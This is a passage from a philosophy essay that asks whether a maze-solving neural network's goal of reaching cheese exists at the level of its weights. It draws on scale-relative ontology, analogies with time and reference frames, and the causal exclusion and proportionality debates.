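Wallace also accepts that ontology is relative to scale, but he disagrees with Ladyman and Ross about what real patterns relate. They use real patterns to relate the entities at one level to the phenomena at that same level, whereas Wallace uses them to relate a higher level to a lower one. On his view, for example, a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of its atoms.

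He reaches this view by rejecting the obvious alternatives. He rejects the idea that fluids and atoms simply belong to separate theories, neither of which is a better guide to what exists, because the two theories are so closely connected. Physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the theory of atoms, and in many cases have calculated values for quantities such as viscosity that match the data. It would be inexplicable if the things these theories describe had nothing to do with each other.

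Wallace also objects to the view that a fluid is just the sum of its atoms. He argues that the sum consists of isolated points in empty space, while the theory of fluids describes something continuous. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to certain broad, smooth components of the particles' distribution, not to a collection of particles. Composition describes waves even less well, because waves are disturbances moving through a medium and are not made up of it. Patterns are more flexible, because a pattern among objects can consist in their properties or movements.

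But patterns can't be Wallace's full answer, because he worries about what the word "real" adds. The rest of his answer is that in physics the mathematics comes first. An account in terms of objects and properties is a translation into ordinary language, and the translation always adds something. For example, physicists represent electromagnetism by assigning an electric and a magnetic vector to every point of space. We could describe this as a thing, the field, with parts in different places, or as only points of space with certain properties. Both descriptions fit the mathematics equally well, and physicists understand the theory perfectly well without choosing between them.

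Questions about what exists are therefore secondary. Atoms exist at atomic scales because the description we use at those scales refers to atoms, and fluids exist at larger scales for the same kind of reason. Each description is justified partly by how well it helps us think and partly by mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

If existing at a scale means appearing in a justified description for that scale, then not existing at that scale can only mean being absent from all such descriptions. The claim about vocabulary is therefore more important than it sounds. It is still true, and unsurprising, that there are no cats at the quantum scale.

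Wallace applies the account to beliefs. We often predict people by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Wallace concludes that if this works reliably, people do have beliefs, at the scales and in the circumstances where it works. The same qualification applies to atoms, so it doesn't make beliefs less real than atoms. Whether a belief can be matched to a particular part of the brain is a further scientific question. Wallace offers this tentatively, since psychology is much less mathematical than physics.

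Wallace adds that the description in terms of beliefs must stay connected to the mechanisms underneath, and that brain damage or LSD can stop it from working. Both versions allow beliefs to be real, but they direct attention to different evidence. On Ladyman and Ross's version, one can start with what people do and ask whether beliefs help to predict it. On Wallace's, one can also ask how the workings of the brain make those predictions come true.

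### Does the thesis claim too much for physics?

McKenzie, in *On The Prospects of an Effective Metaphysics*, sees a tension in *Every Thing Must Go*. Ladyman and Ross criticise other philosophers for reasoning as if quantum mechanics had never been developed. But they also accept the entities of limited theories as real, and classical physics is the standard example of a limited theory. McKenzie therefore asks why philosophers shouldn't study the classical part of the world in its own terms.

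McKenzie's answer depends on separating two kinds of knowledge. Physicists can learn what kinds of objects there are in a limited domain, and what laws they follow, before anyone has a fundamental theory. Many philosophers of physics think, for instance, that quantum theory can explain why large objects have nearly definite positions and momenta and follow nearly classical paths. Metaphysicians ask other questions, such as whether laws are necessary or whether particles are individuals. McKenzie is deeply sceptical that we can answer these without a fundamental theory, and suspects that for non-fundamental things there may be no answers. Success with the physics might not carry over because it is hard to make sense of a law being approximately necessary in the way that a position can be approximately definite.

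Her scepticism is compatible with the claim that the concept of a cat works only over a certain range of scales. It is a more serious problem for the claim that existence itself is relative to a scale, which looks like the sort of thesis she thinks we can't yet know. Waiting for a fundamental theory may not help, because Ladyman holds that, for all we know, there is no fundamental level.

In *Segmenting Ontology*, Elder-Vass accuses Ladyman and Ross of "quantum imperialism". He thinks they learn from quantum mechanics that individual things are not fundamental, then wrongly extend that lesson to everything else. He argues that quantum mechanics may turn out to rest on a deeper theory, as every supposedly fundamental theory has so far. Even if it doesn't, he argues, other sciences describe causes that depend on lasting individual objects, and an account of what exists should include such objects.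 He also finds it unclear which part of quantum mechanics should determine what exists, since its equations are compatible with several very different interpretations.

Ladyman's later work concedes a good deal of this, since he now says that there is no single fundamental physics. The original book is more open to criticism. Bursten's *Anti-Fundamentalist Lessons for Scientific Representation from Scientific Metaphysics* praises its scale relativity but objects to its rule that a hypothesis in another science that conflicts with fundamental physics "should be rejected for that reason alone". If what exists depends on the scale, it is odd that conflict with one science should be enough to reject a hypothesis at any scale. The project's reply, in Interalia Magazine's *Metaphysics Naturalized*, defines fundamental physics as the science that applies most generally across scales. That could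 explain why a biologist's claims about cats must be consistent with physics, but it doesn't make physics a complete list of what exists, which rainforest realists don't need it to be.

Elder-Vass's alternative resembles scale relativity in treating claims about what exists as valid only within limits. But he draws those limits according to the mechanisms at work, dividing the world into quantum, material and social segments. The mechanisms of ordinary material objects depend on how their parts are arranged in space, while social mechanisms depend on people's intentions. A boundary of this kind need not follow a difference in size, so it is a better model for goals than the boundary between cats and quarks.

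### Goals and weights

"There are no goals at the scale of weights" sounds like the claim about cats. But the comparison doesn't hold up well when we look at the different kinds of scale, using the maze network as the example:

| Kind of scale | The cat and its atoms | The goal of reaching the cheese and the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About half a metre, against about 10⁻¹⁰ metres | A weight is a number and has no length |
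| Time | Cats live for years, while atoms vibrate in a tiny fraction of a second | The weights stay the same from run to run, while each pursuit of the cheese lasts for one run |
| Energy | Heat that would destroy the cat can leave its atoms intact | Neither has a characteristic energy |
| Number of parts | About 4 × 10²⁶ atoms in one cat | About 3.5 million weights in one network |

The chips that store the weights have sizes and energies, but the same weights can be stored on very different chips. The usual order of timescales is reversed, because the lower-level items stay fixed. Only the number of parts gives a real parallel, since we should no more expect to find a goal in one weight than a cat in one atom. But "the scale of weights" usually means all the weights together, and those belong to the same network as the goal. The difference is then one of abstraction, because a description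 in terms of goals leaves out nearly all the numbers and keeps only what matters for where the figure is going.

The three readings of the claim about cats give different results when the claim is applied to goals and weights. The claim is trivially true if it is about vocabulary, since the vocabulary of weights has no word for goals. If it is about detection, it is true of a single weight but doubtful for the whole list, because the weights, together with the pictures and the rules, fix the probability of every move. A goal in the weights would be hard to read, like the cat among its atoms, but the information would still be there, unlike the mountain in the telescope's image.

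The bold reading makes existence relative to a scale, but there is hardly a suitable scale for agents and goals. Its defenders could make existence relative to the level of abstraction instead, but the thesis would then lose much of its plausibility. The temperature above which electrons can't stay bound to nuclei is a physical fact, whereas anyone can invent a level of abstraction by choosing which details to ignore.

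One move and a whole run differ in time scale. In some mazes the routes to the cheese and the corner share their first few squares, so an early move is equally good evidence for either destination, and we have to watch the figure until it reaches the fork. Even before then, the weights and the maze fix how likely the network is to take each turning, so it may already be more likely to go to one destination than the other.

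Wallace's question about fluids is more useful here than the question of scale. We can ask whether some quantities calculated from the network's many numbers approximately follow rules of their own, and whether those rules correspond to pursuing the cheese. Even then, the goal might not match any single internal part. Bursten describes C. Kenneth Waters's argument about genes. Early geneticists used the concept of a gene to trace how inherited differences cause differences between organisms, without needing to know what a gene was made of. Molecular biologists later developed concepts of the gene that refer to its physical structure, but on Waters's analysis, a molecular concept flexible enough for scientists to use no longer picks out the fundamental units of heredity, development or evolution.

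## How far levels of description resemble standpoints in time

Most people accept that different things can exist at different times. Dinosaurs existed 150 million years ago and, leaving birds aside, do not exist today. Someone who holds that an agent exists at one level of description but not at another can explain the claim by comparing levels to times, and if the comparison works, the claim is less strange than it sounds.

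### Existing now and existing at all

Philosophers disagree about what the dinosaur example shows. Presentism is the view that only present things exist, so dinosaurs used to exist but now don't exist at all. Eternalism is the view that past, present and future things all exist, each at its own time, much as Bristol and Tokyo both exist in different places.

"Now" and "here" are indexicals, words that pick out different things depending on who uses them, when and where. Someone in the Arctic who says "There are no penguins here" is right, and doesn't mean that penguins are unreal. Eternalists understand "There are no dinosaurs now" in the same way. Presentists think the present is more than just the time at which we happen to be speaking.

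*The Temporal Structure of the World* (Heard, 2022) credits the philosopher John McTaggart with distinguishing two ways of placing events in time. We can call an event past, present or future, which changes as time passes, or we can say that it is earlier than, later than or simultaneous with another event, which never changes. Only the first way depends on a standpoint in time, the moment from which we describe the event.

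### The comparison at its strongest

Lipman, in *Standpoints*, comes close to comparing levels with times. He counts anything as a standpoint if some facts hold relative to it, and his candidates include both times and scales. He writes @*a*[*A*] for "relative to *a*, *A*", as in @noon[Lucy sits]. He works the idea out only for time, but one can write claims about levels in the same way:

- @150 million years ago[there are dinosaurs], @today[there are no dinosaurs]
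- @behaviour[there is an agent], @weights[there is no agent]

On this view, both statements in each line are true, and neither index takes priority over the other. Asking whether the maze network is an agent without naming a level would be like asking whether there are dinosaurs without naming a time. Ladyman and Lorenzetti use similar language when they say that we should index what exists to the domain under consideration.

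The dinosaur example doesn't show that existence itself is relative. Presentism in its usual form privileges one time, so it can't be the model. Eternalism treats all times equally, but on that view dinosaurs simply exist, and the date only specifies where in time they are. The matching view about levels would be that agents simply exist, and that the level only specifies which vocabulary has terms for them. Making existence itself relative requires a third view of time, which is much more controversial than the fact that there were once dinosaurs.

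Kit Fine's 2005 essay *Tense and Reality* maps the possible views of tensed facts, such as the undated fact that Lucy is sitting. Fine found four principles, quoted in Loss (2017), to be jointly inconsistent: reality consists at least partly of tensed facts (realism), no time is privileged (neutrality), what reality consists of is not relative to a time (absolutism), and reality contains no facts with incompatible content (coherence). If Lucy sits at noon and stands at one o'clock, and both times count equally, then reality seems to contain both the fact that she is sitting and the fact that she isn't.

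*Fragmentalism and Tensed Truths* sets out four ways to avoid the contradiction, each of which gives up one principle. They all have counterparts for levels:

| Principle given up | View about time | Counterpart for levels |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | There are only dated facts, such as "Lucy sits at noon" | There are only facts with a level attached |
| Neutrality | The present is privileged | One level, presumably the lowest, is privileged |
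| Absolutism | What reality consists of is relative to a time | What reality consists of is relative to a level |
| Coherence | Reality divides into fragments, each coherent by itself | Each level is a separate fragment |

Fine prefers to give up coherence, and in *The reality of tense* (2006) he again defends tensed facts without a privileged time. But the table doesn't favour relative existence over its rivals. Yudkowsky's claim that only the most basic level exists also has a counterpart in the philosophy of time, namely presentism.

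### Silence and denial

Fine's puzzle depends on the same sentence being true at one time and false at another. For example, "There are no dinosaurs" is true today but was false when dinosaurs lived. Levels of description seldom conflict like this. The vocabulary of weights has no word for agents, so nobody can use it to state that there is no agent. The second line of the comparison should therefore have ended after its first half.

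In Lipman's formal model, every sentence that isn't true at a standpoint is false there. This is reasonable for times, since we can use the same English sentences about the Jurassic and about today. But if we treat a list of weights as the same kind of standpoint, the model makes "there are goals" false there just because the list has no word for goals.

Without the denial, one can accept both that the network has certain weights and that it pursues the cheese, and still keep all four of Fine's principles. Lipman's argument that no description can be complete also loses its force here, because it relies on incompatible things being true at different standpoints. A conflict between levels is easier to produce when their vocabularies share a word.

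### Chance at a time and at a level

List and Pivato (2015) argue in *Emergent Chance* that the objective chance of an event depends on a history, a time and a level of description. A throw of two dice shows the dependence on time. Before the throw, the chance of a pair of ones is 1/36. Once the dice have landed, it is 0 or 1, even if an onlooker can't see them and still has to guess.

To show how chance depends on level, List and Pivato use a system whose state is a number *s* between 0 and 1. If *s* is at most ½, the next state is 2*s*, and otherwise it is 2 − 2*s*. A coarse-graining records only the letter A for numbers up to ½ and B for larger ones. Here are two histories, the first of which is theirs:

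| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history, exact | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| First history, coarse | A | A | B | B | A | B |
| Second history, exact | 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Second history, coarse | A | A | B | A | B | A |

The exact number always determines the next one. But both coarse histories begin A, A, B and then differ, so the first three letters don't determine the fourth. Every sequence of As and Bs is possible, and each sequence of *t* letters results from starting numbers that fill an interval of length 1/2^*t*. List and Pivato therefore suggest giving all sequences of the same length equal chances, as with tosses of a fair coin.

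The exact history, given by the numbers, then has only one possible continuation, while the coarse history, given by the letters, has more than one. These claims are compatible because they concern continuations of different histories. This is the best case for the comparison with time, because level and time both affect the chance and neither has to be a matter of opinion.

Critics of higher-level chance say that it only measures our ignorance of the exact state. List and Pivato reply that a probability is purely a matter of ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once we know the whole history so far, described at the same level. Knowing every letter so far doesn't settle the next one, so by this test the chance of ½ isn't purely a matter of ignorance. They add that this would be true even if we used letters only because we couldn't measure the numbers. The reply works if we may leave the numbers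 out of "the whole history so far", which the critics dispute.

Time and level play different roles even in this theory. The chances that hold on Monday include chances of things happening on Tuesday, so a single statement of chance can connect two times. List and Pivato rule out the corresponding statement about levels, calling it a category mistake to assign a chance to a coarse event on the basis of an exact history. But their mathematics does allow one-way translation from the coarse level to the exact one, which has no counterpart between Monday and Tuesday. "The next letter is B" corresponds to "the next number is above ½", but no statement about the next letter corresponds to "the next number is 4/7".

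### What fixes what

The number 4/7 determines the letter B at the same moment, but other numbers are also compatible with B. The relation between times can be more symmetric. Under Newton's laws, for example, a complete description of colliding billiard balls at one moment normally determines both their past and future motion, if we ignore friction.

However, some laws determine later states from earlier ones but not earlier states from later ones. In List and Pivato's example, the number 2/7 comes after 1/7 at one point in the first history and after 6/7 at another, so you can't work out the previous state from the present one. Similarly, an empty grid in the Game of Life may have been empty a tick earlier or had a single ON cell. One-way determination is therefore not enough to distinguish levels from times.

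A better way to distinguish a step in time from a step between levels is to ask what each depends on. The step in time from 1/7 to 2/7 depends on a law, and a different law would have given another number. The step between levels from 4/7 to B depends only on how we defined the letters, so 4/7 would be a B under any law of motion.

Things at different levels can also share a place and a moment. A glider and its five cells occupy the same part of the grid at the same tick, and switching off the cells removes the glider. A dinosaur and a pigeon can occupy the same place only at different times, and killing the pigeon does not affect the dinosaur. Saying that something exists at one level and not the other is therefore a claim about two descriptions of the same occupied region.

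### Order, choice and complete lists

List and Pivato treat times as a single order, in which one of any two different times is earlier. List notes that his framework also covers scales, domains and subject matters that are only partially ordered, meaning that for some pairs neither is below the other. For example, one coarse-graining of a run through the maze might record whether the figure reached the cheese, and another how many moves it made. Neither result determines the other, so neither description is lower.

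Times and levels also differ in how much choice a speaker has. Heard describes us as free to move about in space but confined to the present. A speaker can't choose which moment "now" refers to, but she can choose a level of description, and can even combine two in one sentence, such as "The figure is heading for the cheese, and this activation is unusually high."

Lipman complicates this contrast by distinguishing between adopting a standpoint in thought and occupying it. Someone who vividly imagines Socrates walking around Athens adopts a past standpoint, but doesn't try to go and see him. So we can adopt other times as easily as other levels, though we occupy only one time. It is unclear whether we occupy a level at all. When someone speaks, there are vibrations in the air, words and perhaps a request, all at once. This makes it hard to see how an indexical for levels could work, since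 nothing about the act of speaking would single out one level as "this" one.

Eternalists can also list what exists at all times together, with dinosaurs under one date and pigeons under another. Ladyman denies that the sciences share a single domain, which suggests that we can't do the same for levels. We could still write a list that labels each entry with its level, but the five cells and the glider would be separate entries even though the state of the cells determines the glider's position and shape. The cells and the glider aren't six things in the sense that a dinosaur and a pigeon are two animals.

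Someone might respond that cells and gliders exist in different ways. Kris McDaniel has argued that there are several ways of existing, so people might exist in one way and numbers in another. Marion (2024), in *Existence Is Not Relativistically Invariant*, replies that these ways must share some basic feature, which is what "exist" basically means. If agents and weights both have that feature, then both exist in the same basic sense, and their differences are further facts about them.

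### Reference frames in relativity

Physics provides a more precise kind of standpoint. An inertial frame is a system for assigning positions and times to events, and it moves at a constant velocity. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two frames in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If an event has position *x* and time *t* in one frame, its position and time in a frame moving at speed *v* in the *x* direction are

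*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*) and *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Over large distances the effect is considerable even at walking speed. Suppose a woman walks at one metre per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, and passes a man on a bench. The events in Andromeda that are present for her are about three days later than those present for him. If only present things exist, the woman and the man disagree about what exists in Andromeda.

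Hilary Putnam used such cases in 1967 to argue against presentism. As Marion reconstructs the argument, *y* can be present for *x*, and *z* present for *y*, while *z* is not present for *x*. If whatever exists for *y* also exists for anyone for whom *y* exists, then presentism implies that *z* both does and doesn't exist for *x*. Putnam concluded that past and future things exist as much as present ones.

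Marion considers rejecting that assumption and letting existence depend on the frame. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that making existence relative would destroy the word's meaning. Marion disagrees. He argues that anyone who accepts that existence is relative to a time already expects what exists to vary, and that relativity just makes it vary with motion too. He admits that this has odd results, since some distant things could stop existing for you when you decide to leave the room.

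Marion's reply is some help to people who think existence is relative to a level, because it removes one reason for calling the idea meaningless. In some ways frames resemble levels better than times do. A physicist can choose any frame for a calculation, and several frames can describe the same events. But the transformation between frames has an inverse. To get back, we use the same formulas with −*v* instead of *v*, so that

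*t* = γ(*t*′ + *vx*′/*c*²).

Every event has a position and time in both frames, and changing frames loses none of this information. Treating all frames equally is reasonable because a description in one contains everything needed to produce the others. This reason doesn't apply to weights and behaviour, because a coarse-graining can't be inverted, just as a numerical score can't be recovered from a grade of B.

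Fine also applies his fragments to relativity. In *Fine's Fragmentalist Interpretation of Special Relativity*, Hofweber and Lange (2016) object that this conflicts with the proper explanation of why various facts hold. The worry is at least as serious for levels of description, where it resembles Wallace's objection to treating fluids and atoms as the subjects of unconnected theories.

### Timescale and position in time

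Levels of description correspond to timescales, not to positions in time. A timescale is the length of the period we describe, or how finely we divide it, while a position is a date. A photograph's exposure time is its timescale, and the moment someone took it is its position. The interactions of cells in a muscle fibre and the movement of a running animal go on at the same moment, but Ladyman notes that we can separate them because they happen on different timescales.

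Timescales are easy to confuse with dates. Ladyman describes the early universe's lack of ordinary matter in terms of "very long timescales", but this lack is a fact about a date, since a long period stretching from then to the present contains many tables.

A description of a trillionth of a second in the Jurassic might not distinguish a living dinosaur from one that had just died, because that is far too short for a heartbeat. We could say that there are no living dinosaurs at that timescale, just as we could say that there is no agent in a single weight. But living dinosaurs did exist then, and a description of a longer period would show them, whereas a description of today would show none at any timescale.

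Heard links timescale and position in time more boldly. In his thesis, there are only relations of earlier and later at the scale of instants and extremely short durations, and a changing present, with a past and a future, emerges at longer ones. If he is right, standpoints in time exist only at longer timescales. This isn't independent evidence for scale relativity, because Heard starts from Ladyman and Ross's view of what exists. But it shows how timescale and position in time differ, since on his account the timescale determines whether any events are past, and the date determines which ones.

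### A goal at two training steps

The maze network can have its goal at one time and not another, which allows a direct comparison with levels. Suppose researchers save the network at step 0, before training, and again at step 100,000. At step 0 the weights are random and the figure wanders. At step 100,000 the figure reliably heads for nearby cheese. For now, "the goal" means only this pattern of behaviour, which is absent at step 0 and present at step 100,000. At step 100,000, the goal is present in the behaviour but absent from the list of weights, in the sense that the list has no entry for it.

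Some inferences work in both cases. The goal's absence at step 0 doesn't make it an illusion at step 100,000, and its absence from the list doesn't make it an illusion in the behaviour. In both cases, the statement that mentions the goal is consistent with the one that leaves it out, as long as we say what each is about.

Other inferences work for times but not for levels of description. If the goal is absent at one training step and present at another, something must have changed. Training changed the weights, and the researchers could test copies saved during training to find roughly when the goal appeared. The list of weights at step 100,000 and the behaviour at that step belong to the same unchanged model, so there is no halfway point between them to look for.

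The researchers can keep the goal from ever appearing by not training the network of step 0. But they can't remove the tendency to head for the cheese while keeping the weights of step 100,000 and the same pictures and rules. The tendency supervenes on these, so removing it would require changing at least one of them.

What we can learn from the weights differs too. The weights at step 0 don't determine which goal training will produce, because that also depends on factors such as where the cheese is during training. By step 100,000, training has determined the goal. Someone who can't find it in the weights then has a problem of interpretation, which more training won't solve.

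The most serious mistake would be to treat "not in the weights" as if it meant "not yet". At step 0, it is correct to say that the network won't pursue the cheese, because it hasn't acquired the goal. At step 100,000, the figure would go for the cheese even though a description of the file would mention only numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude from that description that the network won't pursue the cheese.

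The two cases also differ in how the goal comes about. Training happens first and causes the network to have the goal later. The network has the goal as soon as it has the finished weights, given the same pictures and rules, so no further causal process is needed. When the figure turns towards the cheese, the weights and the goal are both present, and either can help explain the move.

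## Whether a goal causes anything its parts do not

If the weights, the picture and the rules of the game fix how likely the figure is to turn towards the cheese, the goal seems to have no further effect. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) traces it to work by Norman Malcolm in 1968, which Jaegwon Kim later refined. Kim wrote about mental states and brains, but his argument applies to anything that supervenes on physical states without being identical to one of them.

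### The exclusion argument

Applied to goals, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Completeness: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. No overdetermination: physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
3. Distinctness: a goal is not identical to any physical state.
4. Therefore, goals do not cause physical effects, such as movements.

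The usual case for completeness is that physicists have explained many kinds of event without needing to cite a distinctively mental cause. Some philosophers still reject completeness. Lynne Rudder Baker, for example, argues that we should give it up if it conflicts with our practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. This reply is not promising for a neural network, because the program computes every output by arithmetic, which leaves no step for a goal to cause.

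The no-overdetermination premise allows occasional exceptions, such as a victim hit by two bullets at once, either of which would have killed him. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human movement had two independent causes like that. The distinctness premise usually rests on multiple realisability. If several physical states can realise the same goal, the goal can't be identical to just one of them.

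Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the reasoning with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points at his town at dawn and believes he is making the clocks boom and the sun rise. We think he is deluded, because the turning cogwheels are enough to make the clock boom. Events in his brain and muscles are also enough to move his finger, so by the same reasoning his decision to point is as irrelevant to his finger moving as his pointing is to the sunrise.

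Kim used the argument to show that mental states can't cause behaviour if they are distinct from neural states. Someone who is sure that goals cause behaviour can therefore use it to conclude that each goal is identical to a physical state.

### From idle goals to no agents

A property can be present when something happens without helping to cause it. When a soprano shatters a glass with a high note, the pitch and volume matter, but the meaning of the word she is singing does not. If the exclusion argument works, goals are likewise present when an agent acts but do not contribute to what happens.

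Many philosophers also accept the Eleatic Principle, that to exist is to have causal powers. Together with the exclusion argument, it implies that there are no goals, and so no agents, if agents are things that act in pursuit of goals. Agents are in doubt even without this principle, because if goals exist but never influence what a body does, it is hard to see how the body's movements could be anyone's actions.

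The Eleatic Principle is open to doubt, since numbers cause nothing and many people believe they exist. The exclusion argument also applies to much more than goals. Temperatures and hurricanes supervene on physical states that could have been different in detail, so the argument casts doubt on whether they cause anything either. If there is no lowest level, as Ladyman thinks possible, the argument would rule out the causes at every level in favor of those below, and nothing would cause anything.

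The argument that excludes goals as causes would also exclude weights and activations. Different chips can store the same numbers, so the argument would treat the electrical charges as the causes instead of the numbers. It therefore can't support the claim that the weights cause a model's behaviour and the goal doesn't.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) credits Yablo with introducing the idea of proportionality in 1992. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that the target's being red caused her to peck, or that its being scarlet did. Yablo's weaker claim is that the first statement is preferable. His stronger claim is that the first is true and the second false, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

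His later paper gives an exact test. One candidate cause *x* screens off another, *y*, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. A cause must not be screened off by any of its parts, and it must screen off anything it is part of. "Part" is used here in an unusual sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet in roughly the way that "it is cold" is part of "it is cold and wet". If the target had been red without being scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so its redness screens off its scarletness, which therefore fails the test.

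This use of "part" also provides a reply to the exclusion argument. Yablo accepts that a mental state is distinct from the brain state that realises it, but denies that the two are separate in the way that two bullets are. If we train a pigeon to peck at patches that are both red and round, the combination of red and round is sufficient for a peck, but nobody concludes that the redness was irrelevant. The premise that there is no overdetermination is plausible for rival causes, but a part is not a rival of the whole that contains it.

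Other philosophers, whom *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* calls "conciliationists", give a simpler reply to the same premise. They hold that a higher-level property and its physical realiser both cause the effect, and that this sort of overdetermination is unproblematic. Double causes are suspicious when they depend on a coincidence, as when two marksmen happen to fire together, but a goal is always present when its realiser is.

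### Six microstates and two doors

James Woodward's interventionism gives "cause" a more practical meaning. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* from outside, in a way that could affect *Y* only through *X*, would change *Y*. By this standard, a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, build on this and similar theories. On their account, the presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if every relevantly similar situation with *F* has *G*, and every relevantly similar situation without *F* lacks *G*. In their example, a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient who took exactly 150 mg recovered because he took at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, since 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, since 200 mg would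 also have cured him.

Now consider an agent that faces two doors and has six possible microstates:

| Microstate | Goal it realises | Door chosen | Pauses first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants the left door | Left | Yes |
| 2 | Wants the left door | Left | No |
| 3 | Wants the left door | Left | No |
| 4 | Wants the right door | Right | No |
| 5 | Wants the right door | Right | No |
| 6 | Wants the right door | Right | No |

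Suppose the agent is in microstate 1 and takes the left door, and all six microstates count as relevantly similar. Wanting the left door meets both conditions, because microstates 1 to 3 all lead to the left door and 4 to 6 lead to the right. Being in microstate 1 fails the second condition, because the agent would also have gone left in microstate 2 or 3. So the goal made a difference to which door the agent took, but the exact microstate did not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because a higher-level cause rules out a lower-level one.

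The pause is caused by being in microstate 1, not by wanting the left door. Being in microstate 1 meets both conditions, while wanting the left door fails the first, because the agent also wants the left door in microstates 2 and 3 but doesn't pause. This is upwards exclusion, in which the lower-level cause rules out the higher-level one, and it is the only direction of exclusion that Kim's argument allows. Whether goals or microstates are the causes has no general answer, because it can differ between two things that the same agent does in the same second.

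List and Menzies also prove that causes at both levels can coexist. If only microstates 1 and 4 are relevantly similar, then the goal and the microstate both count as causes of the choice of door, because no remaining case has a different microstate but the same goal. So which of them counts as a cause depends on the alternatives we compare. Woodward accepts that this varies with context and between sciences. The table stays the same, though, and a narrow comparison just leaves out some of its rows.

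Passing the test doesn't show that the goal adds any influence of its own, since microstate 1 is enough to send the agent left and nobody can remove the goal while keeping that microstate. It also gives no reason to prefer the word "wants", because the description "in microstate 1, 2 or 3" meets exactly the same conditions without mentioning goals. The goal makes a difference that no single microstate makes, but the three microstates taken as a group make the same difference.

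Critics sometimes object that a mental property becomes irrelevant once we hold all the physical properties fixed. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied in 1987 that the same test counts against the physical properties. A man who decides to turn on the light would still flip the switch if that decision had different physical properties. In the table, replacing microstate 1 with microstate 2 likewise leaves the door unchanged.

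Woodward's own example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, where researchers recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach and the exact firing pattern did not. The recordings support the prediction, but the causal claim also requires that the monkey would have reached for the same target if its neurons had fired in a different pattern that realised the same intention. In a neural network, researchers can check such claims directly by overwriting activations, and causal abstraction is the formal treatment of interventions at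 two levels.

### Goals about things outside the agent

Goals such as wanting the cheese raise a further difficulty because they depend partly on the agent's surroundings. If someone connected an identical network to a game in which the same yellow pixels stood for a trap, it would make the same moves. A critic could conclude that the network's internal state causes the moves without any contribution from its connection to cheese.

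Yablo discusses the human version, in which a person on another planet wants a liquid that looks like water but isn't, and reaches out just as we would. He replies that the critic's standard, which he calls superproportionality, is too strict. It requires a cause to screen off every other candidate, not just the wholes that contain it, and not to be screened off by any of them. Hardly anything could meet it. If each screening-off question is treated as a coin toss, the chance that no candidate qualifies is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five. Yablo admits that these statistics are crude, but he also has a better argument. Events between a cause and its effect would screen off the cause, so by this standard nothing could cause a later event.

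He also gives a positive reason for mentioning the surroundings, using Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. So many different bodily states would count as wanting this that no manageable anatomical description could group them, but they are easy to group by their relation to the roof. This reason may apply less to the maze network, which is small enough that researchers might find a usable description of the relevant activations that doesn't mention cheese.

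### Acting through the parts

Some philosophers defend higher-level causes by claiming that they act on the levels below. Ladyman considers this incoherent if it means that they intervene directly at the lower level, because a higher-level thing acts through its parts. He still accepts higher-level causes. When someone heats a sealed container of gas, the rise in temperature is the difference-making cause of the rise in pressure, although every change in temperature comes with a change in the molecules.

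Similarly, changing the goal of the agent at the doors from the left door to the right is the same event as the agent moving from one of the first three microstates to one of the last three, so the goal doesn't cause that move. The goal can still affect small things that happen later, such as which muscle cells contract when the agent reaches for a handle. This is downward causation only in the harmless sense that the cause belongs to a higher-level description than the effect.

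### Causing and explaining

Kim would not accept any of this as a refutation. He understood causation as production, which he called "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". On his view, the choice of door depends on the goal only because the goal depends on a microstate that produces the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mental property in this position a "freeloader".

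List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose idea of causation he relies on, explains what production is. Woodward suggested that one event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of conditions. But by that test, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not getting pregnant, though the pill has nothing to do with it. This is a good objection, but Kim could look for a better account, perhaps one based on physical processes. He would then need to show that microstates, but not goals, produce effects.

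Proportionality also has critics. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, keeps the idea but replaces List and Menzies's version with one closer to Yablo's. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that anyone who wants to rescue mental causes from exclusion should not rely on proportionality. The drug example shows why one might resist proportionality. The patient swallowed exactly 150 mg, and it is odd to deny that this dose cured him just because a larger one would have worked too. "At least 150 mg" is more informative, since it tells a doctor what to give the next patient. That makes it a better explanation, but it supports only Yablo's weaker claim about the pigeon.

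Woodward later moved towards a weaker position, that proportionality permits us to use coarse variables but doesn't require us to. He responds to the objection that an exact physical description would satisfy proportionality best by saying that nobody ever has one. That reply is less convincing for a neural network, because anyone with the network's weights can compute every activation, even if they don't know the exact state of the chip.

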